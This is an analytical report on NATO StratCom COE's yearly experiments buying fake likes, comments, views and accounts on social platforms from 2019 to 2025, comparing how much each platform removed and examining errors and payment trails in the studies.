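Instagram did the least to block the purchased engagement. The comments appeared within an hour and stayed up. The Instagram posts received 103 comments and 1,803 likes, but NATO StratCom COE swapped the two numbers in its announcement of the results.

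On Facebook, all the likes arrived within an hour, but about half had disappeared by the fourth day. The provider then added more, and after eight days about half the number ordered remained. All the shares stayed. Most of the accounts appeared to belong to real people, almost all in Asia, who were earning money from the work. On Twitter, one post never received its likes, and the other had received about half by the end. About 10% of the retweets disappeared within eight days, but none of the replies did.

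Bay and colleagues concluded that the platforms protected the senators no better than anyone else, because providers delivered the engagement about as quickly and completely as on ordinary accounts, and the platforms removed about as much of it. The platforms removed a larger share of the accounts that the researchers reported than of those in the main test. Within five days Instagram removed 16 of the 40 reported accounts, compared with 1 of 100 in the main test. Facebook removed 10 of 60, compared with 9 of 100, and Twitter removed 5 of 50, compared with 7 of 100.

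The Instagram gap is far too large to be chance. The researchers acknowledged that accounts active on political posts might receive closer scrutiny, but they could not rule out other causes. The Instagram accounts were simple, with few or no friends and no content of their own, so they may have been easier to identify than those in the main test. With only six posts, the experiment supports the researchers' conclusion for likes and comments but does not settle the question for reported accounts.

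### What the companies told the Associated Press

Associated Press' *Social Media Manipulation Affects Even US Senators* includes responses from four companies. Facebook said it had spent years strengthening its detection systems and that it concentrated on the accounts that could do the most harm. Yoel Roth of Twitter said the study reflected the company's "immense effort" to improve public conversation. YouTube said it had removed more than 2 million videos in the third quarter of 2020 for breaking its spam rules. TikTok said it had zero tolerance for inauthentic behaviour and was investing in automated technology and outside testing.

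As in 2019, none of the companies disputed the measurements in their replies. YouTube's figure concerned videos, while the researchers had measured likes, comments and views. Facebook's reply was more relevant, since the company was in effect objecting that harmless posts are a poor test. Bay told the Associated Press that the differences between platforms strengthened the case for regulation, and compared the platforms to cars with and without seatbelts.

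### The 2021 experiment and the talks with the companies

In 2021 the researchers added VKontakte, a Russian social network. VKontakte removed 70% of the fake accounts within four weeks, compared with an average of 14% on the other platforms. But it left almost all of the accounts' engagement online, as Instagram had done with likes in 2019.

TikTok improved most. It removed almost none of the purchased engagement in 2020 but about 15% in 2021, when providers also took longer to deliver. Bay and colleagues credited the company's own efforts, but they had discussed possible improvements with TikTok during the year, so the experiments may have contributed.

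Facebook fell from first place to last on blocking fake accounts, mainly because the researchers had changed the test. They had previously tried to create accounts themselves to judge how hard it was, but now used the market price. Facebook accounts cost 1.3 cents each, the lowest price of any platform. In 2022 the researchers combined the two methods and used the cheapest offer instead of the average price. Facebook accounts then cost 12 cents each, the highest price, and Facebook returned to first place.

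In January and February 2022 the researchers discussed their preliminary results with Twitter, TikTok, Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. VKontakte did not reply to repeated requests. Twitter said that 90% of the accounts involved had since disappeared, and that the posts had attracted little or no attention from real users. Its automated systems had removed some accounts and its investigators had removed others. The researchers had sent each company a sample of the manipulated posts, so the 90% figure does not show how many accounts Twitter would have found on its own.

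The companies mainly objected that such small purchases fell below their thresholds, and said that their systems would catch larger campaigns and limit their reach. The researchers accepted that they could not ethically test this, but argued that serious manipulators also avoid thresholds by spreading their activity over more time, accounts and posts. They added that a system meant to catch sophisticated manipulation should be able to catch the primitive kind.

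TikTok reported that it prevented 16.6 billion fake likes in the third quarter of 2021 and removed another 204 million after delivery. The experiment measured what happened to engagement that was delivered, so its removal rates would leave out most of the fake likes TikTok stopped.

### The 2022 experiment

Fredheim and colleagues found that no platform had improved overall since 2021, although every platform except Instagram did slightly better on at least one criterion. The average share of fake accounts removed within four weeks fell from 25% to 16%. Twitter's rate fell from 55% to 26%, while TikTok's rose from 2% to 12%. But TikTok removed only about 3% of fake engagement, losing most of its earlier gain in that area.

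In 2022, providers delivered 89% of the engagement within a day, up from 77% in 2021 and 60% in 2020. The researchers took the increase as a sign that the platforms' defences had weakened. A change of providers may explain part of it, since the 2022 experiment was the first of the three to include Indian and Nigerian ones. Providers also often delivered more than the researchers had ordered, which may have raised the percentage.

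The reporting test had its worst result so far. The researchers reported 150 accounts on each platform, and after five days Facebook had removed 3%, TikTok and VKontakte 1% each, and the others none. Most of the accounts reported in 2021 were still online a year later.

The same accounts worked for customers on opposite sides of the war in Ukraine. Some spread the false claim that the United States had biological weapons laboratories there, and others left positive comments under a post in which President Zelenskyy asked for arms. On Facebook, accounts promoted five government ministries of Azerbaijan. The researchers still believed that most customers were commercial.

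Only TikTok and YouTube answered the researchers' questions in 2022. The researchers concluded from their talks with the companies that platforms were focusing less on keeping fake accounts out and more on limiting how many people saw those accounts' posts. Outsiders could hardly check whether this worked, because only Twitter and VKontakte showed how many views an ordinary post had. The researchers therefore wanted regulators to request this information under the Digital Services Act, a European Union law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risk of manipulation.

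### Card payments despite sanctions

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western sanctions on Russian finance cut providers off from foreign payments. They soon got around this by using payment gateways, services that combine several payment methods. Fredheim and colleagues tested three routes, and all three worked. An Apple Pay payment went through immediately in Russian roubles. A Visa card from the financial company Revolut was charged in Kazakhstani tenge. The third payment went through a financial company with an Estonian licence.

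The tests showed that ordinary Western customers could still pay Russian providers, but did not establish which company, if any, had broken the sanctions. The Centre had earlier proposed that payment companies cut off the sellers, but a gateway can switch to another bank or country. In the 2025 experiment, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that providers relied mainly on cryptocurrency, which makes payments harder to trace.

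## The experiments of 2024 and 2025

The Centre ran no experiment in 2023. It ran the next one in August and September 2024, half a year after the Digital Services Act took full effect, and found that the platforms removed little more than they had in 2022. In the following experiment, from September to November 2025, all six platforms from the earlier rounds removed more of the purchased engagement than they had the year before, and X removed more than half. But the researchers also hired more providers and bought on a larger scale, so better defences may explain only part of the improvement.

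### The 2024 experiment

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought engagement on 44 posts from six providers: two American, two Russian, one British and one Italian. For €58 they received 11,725 likes, 8,233 views, 3,150 shares and 1,150 comments, about as much engagement as €168 had bought in 2022. The American and British providers were the cheapest and a Russian one was the most expensive, which surprised the researchers.

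After four weeks, 86% of the engagement was still online, down from 93% in 2022. The mix of purchases again explains much of the drop, because views fell from 58% of all items to 34%. If the platforms removed no views, about 79% of the likes, comments and shares were still online, close to the figure for 2020.

X did much better than the other platforms. It let through only half of the comments and 43% of the reposts the researchers ordered, although it accepted all the likes. It also removed 50% of the fake accounts within four weeks, compared with an average of 15% across the six platforms. Of the accounts the researchers reported in 2022, only 11% were still active on X, compared with 82% to 95% on YouTube and TikTok. Providers completed 93% of the engagement within a day, up from 89% in 2022.

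### Why the Digital Services Act seemed to change little

The Digital Services Act entered into force in November 2022 and applied in full from February 2024, according to PPC Land's *cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises*. The researchers had expected the act to improve platforms' detection, but they concluded that European regulation had made very little difference to their results. They attributed this mainly to the small size of the test. Platforms weigh many signals before they flag an account or a post, and a small purchase may not trigger enough of them.

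The researchers did not accept this as an excuse because manipulators can split up large campaigns, as the Centre had argued in 2022, and X had now shown that a platform can catch small purchases. They also mentioned that moderating many languages is difficult and that public reporting is patchy. Meta, for example, published the number of fake accounts it removed from Facebook but not from Instagram. Of the companies the researchers contacted, only Meta and TikTok discussed the results. Google asked for more information without offering a view, and X did not reply. The researchers wanted regulators to require reports on influence operations and impose stricter penalties.

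The explanation is plausible, but the experiment is a weak test of the Act. The Act does not set a share of fake likes that platforms must remove, and the researchers had no comparison group outside its reach. The lack of a comparison group also means that nobody can credit the Act with the better results of 2025, when Russia's VKontakte improved the most at removing accounts. In October 2025, while the next experiment was under way, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had breached the Act's transparency rules.

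### A larger experiment in 2025

For the 2025 experiment, the researchers added Bluesky, a social network similar to X, and raised the number of providers to ten. They labelled two providers as American, two as British, two as Russian, and one each as Italian, Estonian, Chinese and Indian, though they had not verified every provider's location. They set up 28 accounts, four per platform, and bought engagement on 126 posts. The published totals are 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, plus an unstated number of followers. The researchers identified 30,011 accounts that delivered the engagement.

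Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues published the results on 30 January 2026. In June, Press.pl's *Kampanię dezinformacyjną można kupić już za tysiąc złotych. Raport NATO* still treated them as the Centre's current annual findings. No report on a 2026 experiment appears to have come out by early December.

The table shows the percentage of purchased engagement still online after four weeks, and the percentage of identified fake accounts that each platform had removed after five weeks in 2025.

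| Platform | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | Accounts removed, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (Twitter until 2023) | 74.2 | 83.4 | 82.3 | 61.9 | 43.4 | 82 |
| YouTube | 97.2 | 92.4 | 90.0 | 78.7 | 56.2 | 55 |
| VKontakte | not tested | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 70.4 | 96 |
| Facebook | 96.5 | 98.5 | 99.5 | 93.5 | 79.4 | 39 |
| TikTok | 99.7 | 84.8 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 68.1 or 83.1 | 4 |
| Instagram | 91.8 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 98.6 | 84.0 | 22 |
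| Bluesky | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 100.0 | 55 |

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues report that platforms removed an average of 50.4% of fake accounts, the highest rate in the series. This is the simple average of the seven platforms:

(96 + 82 + 55 + 55 + 39 + 22 + 4) / 7 = 50.4

The share of all 30,011 accounts that the platforms removed could differ from half, because it depends on how many accounts were on each platform, which the researchers do not state. In 2019, 76% of the identified accounts were on Instagram. If the same was true in 2025, and the rest were spread evenly over the other six platforms, the platforms would have removed only about 30% of all the accounts.

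### How VKontakte removed the accounts but kept the likes

VKontakte removed 96% of the fake accounts, but 70% of the purchased engagement stayed online. It often deleted accounts without subtracting their likes and comments from the totals on posts, as Instagram had done with likes in 2019. Bluesky removed 55% of the accounts and none of the engagement.

The two percentages also cover partly different activity. Researchers can check only the accounts they identify, and some engagement doesn't show which accounts delivered it. In 2024, for instance, they could not identify the accounts behind shares on Facebook and VKontakte, and on YouTube and TikTok they could identify only the commenters.

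VKontakte's purge made little difference to customers, since most of the engagement they had bought remained. It mattered more to providers, who have to replace the removed accounts before serving the next customer. A fake VKontakte account cost 71.5 cents in 2025, far more than on any other platform, while one on Instagram cost less than a cent. Providers also took longest to deliver on VKontakte. The researchers said VKontakte's results would be consistent with wider efforts to tighten digital control, but that they could not determine the cause.

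### Whether the years can be compared

The mix of purchases changed in every round. Views, which platforms seldom remove, made up 96% of the items bought in 2020, 34% in 2024 and, based on the published totals, 28% in 2025. This shift would tend to lower the overall share of purchased engagement that stayed online, even if no platform changed its behaviour.

Weighting each platform equally reduces the problem, because a huge order of views on one platform no longer dominates the average. For the six platforms tested since 2021, the average share of engagement still online was 93% in 2021, 95% in 2022 and 89% in 2024, then 67% or 69% in 2025, depending on which TikTok figure is right. The 2025 drop of about 20 percentage points is much larger than any earlier change, but this average can't correct for a different mix of engagement within each platform.

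The providers also changed. Their number rose from three in 2020 to ten in 2025, and the researchers do not publish results for each one. All six platforms improved in the same year, including a Russian network that has little in common with the others. Several companies may have strengthened their defences at once, but the same pattern would appear if the researchers had bought from more careless providers, whose accounts are easier to catch. Buying from at least one of the same providers each year, and reporting its results separately, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

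The size of the purchases may also affect the removal rate. In 2025 the researchers bought about four times as many items as in 2024, and the average post received roughly 790 of them, up from 550. If small purchases escape the platforms' systems, as the companies argued in 2022, larger orders would raise the removal rate even if those systems had not improved.

The account figures have two further problems. The researchers waited five weeks in 2025 instead of four. If each platform removed accounts at a steady pace, the extra week explains about five of the 50 percentage points, and less if most removals came early. The 2025 report also gives lower averages for earlier years than the 2024 report did: 20%, 14% and 13% for 2021, 2022 and 2024, instead of 25%, 16% and 15%. The lower figures match the sum of six platforms' rates divided by seven. They make the improvement look slightly larger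 than it was.

### Errors in the 2025 report

The share of engagement remaining on TikTok is 68.13% in the report's table but 83.13% in its text. The figure in the text is more likely to be right, because TikTok is grouped there with Instagram among the weaker performers. At 68.13%, TikTok would have done better than Facebook and VKontakte, which are praised in the same passage.

According to the summary, X removed about half of the fake accounts, which was the 2024 result, but the detailed results put the figure at 82%. The summary also places the experiment two and a half years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which was true in 2024 but not in late 2025, so the researchers probably reused some of the older text.

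The cost of the experiment is also unclear. The report gives €252 as the price of both the engagement on ordinary posts and a separate test with advertisements. PPC Land attributed the sum to the ordinary posts, and Press.pl to the advertisements. Press.pl's reading fits the details better, since the researchers list €130 for running the advertisements and €121 for comments on them. The ten payments to providers that Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit examined came to about $230, or roughly €200, which may be closer to the cost of the ordinary engagement.

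The number of shares given for 2025, 16,025, is also suspicious because it is exactly the number of likes, comments and shares combined in 2024. If this is a copying error, the true number of shares is unknown, and so is the proportion of the 2025 purchases that were views.

These errors do not change the finding that fake engagement was cheap and that most of it survived on six of the seven platforms, but they make small differences unreliable.

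### User reports and TikTok's reply

Five weeks after purchase, the researchers reported a sample of the surviving fake accounts to the platforms. Within five days Facebook had removed nearly a quarter of its sample and Bluesky 23%, while the other platforms had removed between 2% and 8%. At its earlier pace, Facebook would have removed about 7% in five days without the reports, so they probably had an effect there. X removed only 2.5%, compared with about 22% at its earlier pace. It had apparently already removed the accounts it could recognise, and the reports did little to help it find the rest.

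TikTok was the only company to answer the researchers' questions in 2025. It said it used rules, specialist teams, machine learning and monitoring of the market for fake accounts, and that its own tracking showed improvement from year to year. As evidence, it pointed to the Centre's finding that TikTok had removed more fake engagement than in 2024, which is true with either of the two published figures.

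The researchers then showed TikTok a sample of the manipulated posts. The company removed the fake activity from those posts but not from the others. TikTok could evidently recognise fake engagement once someone pointed it out, so its weakness was in finding it unprompted. Measuring removals only in that sample would have made its defences look almost perfect.

### Advertisements

The researchers had announced in the 2024 report that they would test advertising, because fake accounts mostly amplify a message without giving it an audience of its own, whereas the platform itself shows an advertisement to users. They bought ready-made advertising accounts for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. They found none on sale for X, so they set up an ordinary fake account there to run advertisements. According to PPC Land, a YouTube advertising account cost €12.93, compared with about 7 cents for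 an ordinary one, and Facebook and Instagram advertising accounts cost €1.44 each.

The advertising campaigns brought 206,234 views and 200 likes for €130. The researchers did not buy views or likes from providers because they expected the advertisements to attract them on their own. On X, €10 would have bought about 156,000 fake views, far more than the same amount spent on advertising, but an advertisement can reach people who actually see it.

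The researchers also ordered fake comments on the advertisements. After three days, Instagram posts had received 340% of the number ordered, X posts about 25%, YouTube posts 21%, Facebook posts less than 1% and TikTok posts none. Facebook and TikTok did well on this test, but both had run advertisements from fake accounts, arguably a more serious failure than allowing fake comments.

### AI-generated posts and AI-run accounts

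The researchers generated half of their posts with AI and wrote the other half by hand, then bought the same amount of engagement for each half. Providers delivered faster to the AI-generated posts on X and Instagram, and faster to the handmade ones on Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte. The researchers suggested that the last three platforms were better at limiting AI-generated manipulation. This inference is weak because delivery speed also depends on the provider, and the report contains no statistical test of the differences.

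A second test had a clearer outcome. The researchers set up a system that generated text, images and video and published them through fake accounts. After the initial setup, it needed no human help, and it worked on every platform in the experiment. For €10, it could produce about 40 to 2,500 items, depending on their type and quality.

The report's claims about more humanlike fake accounts come from Cyabra, a company that sells tools for detecting them. Cyabra compared data from 2018 to 2023 with data from 2024 and 2025 and concluded that older fake accounts mainly interacted with each other, whereas newer ones use AI to write relevant comments under posts by journalists, influencers and politicians, where real users will read them. In its main example, the debate about Russian drones entering Polish airspace in September 2025, Cyabra classified 22% of 3,622 profiles as fake. It called this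 far above normal but gave no baseline. Its own analysts checked the classifications, so there was no independent estimate of how many real users it had mistaken for fake ones.

Other evidence supports part of this account. In *Manufactured debate*, Wackenreuther, Katzlinger and colleagues (2026) examined at least 17.5 million comments on the Facebook and Instagram accounts of European public broadcasters and found systematic manipulation, most of all on posts about Iran. Their findings show that news comment sections are a target, but not that AI wrote the comments. The Centre has since published a separate report on the subject, *Beyond Spam Bots*. EPDE (2026), a network of election observers, says the report mainly covers amplification by systems built on large language models.

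### Where the money went

The researchers paid the ten providers in cryptocurrency. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit tried to trace the payments but could link only four to a provider. The other six passed through Cryptomus and Heleket, payment services that pool money from many customers, so public transaction records do not show where each payment went next.

| Provider label | Period | Payments received | Total |
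|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | September 2023 to October 2025 | 681 | $265,261 |
| British, second | July 2023 to October 2025 | 1,307 | $123,714 |
| American | April 2023 to October 2025 | 42 | $36,152 |
| British, first | January to October 2025 | 77 | $7,808 |

These totals cover one address per provider, and a provider can easily open more, so they are more likely to understate its income than to overstate it. They cannot be used to estimate the size of the whole market. The number of payments does not equal the number of customers. Most of the Russian provider's money arrived through Cryptomus, which may have combined many orders into one transfer. The analysts inferred from the pattern of payments that the Russian and American providers used their addresses only for customers' money.

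The Russian provider's income was high in 2024 and fell after that year's elections. The analysts pointed out the timing, but the records don't show what the customers had bought. They also raised a possible breach of European sanctions, because the provider received its money in an account at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Whether the sanctions applied depends on which Binance company held the account and whether the account's owner was Russian, and the analysts could confirm neither.

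### What the accounts promoted

The accounts still worked mostly for commercial customers, including cryptocurrency scammers. The researchers identified 6,632 accounts in 2024. Those on X posted the widest range of political content, mostly supporting Donald Trump's campaign or attacking the Democrats, though some praised Kamala Harris. On TikTok, accounts promoted criticism of Moldova's pro-European president, Maia Sandu. In 2025, accounts on X spread criticism of the Digital Services Act, some on Bluesky followed critics of Trump, and others on Facebook followed Indian politicians and opponents of Argentina's president, Javier Milei.

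The new theme in 2025 was China's military. Hundreds of Facebook accounts followed pages that presented themselves as Chinese news sources, one of which was labelled "China state-controlled media". Accounts on X shared posts describing China's forces as superior to those of the United States. The researchers found similar material on YouTube and TikTok, but no political or military content on Instagram.

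The researchers took this as a possible sign of growing demand for such content but cautioned that they could not establish the cause. Their choice of providers could also explain it, because they list a Chinese provider for 2025 but none for 2024, and that provider may have had more customers interested in China. The report does not say which provider's accounts promoted the military content.
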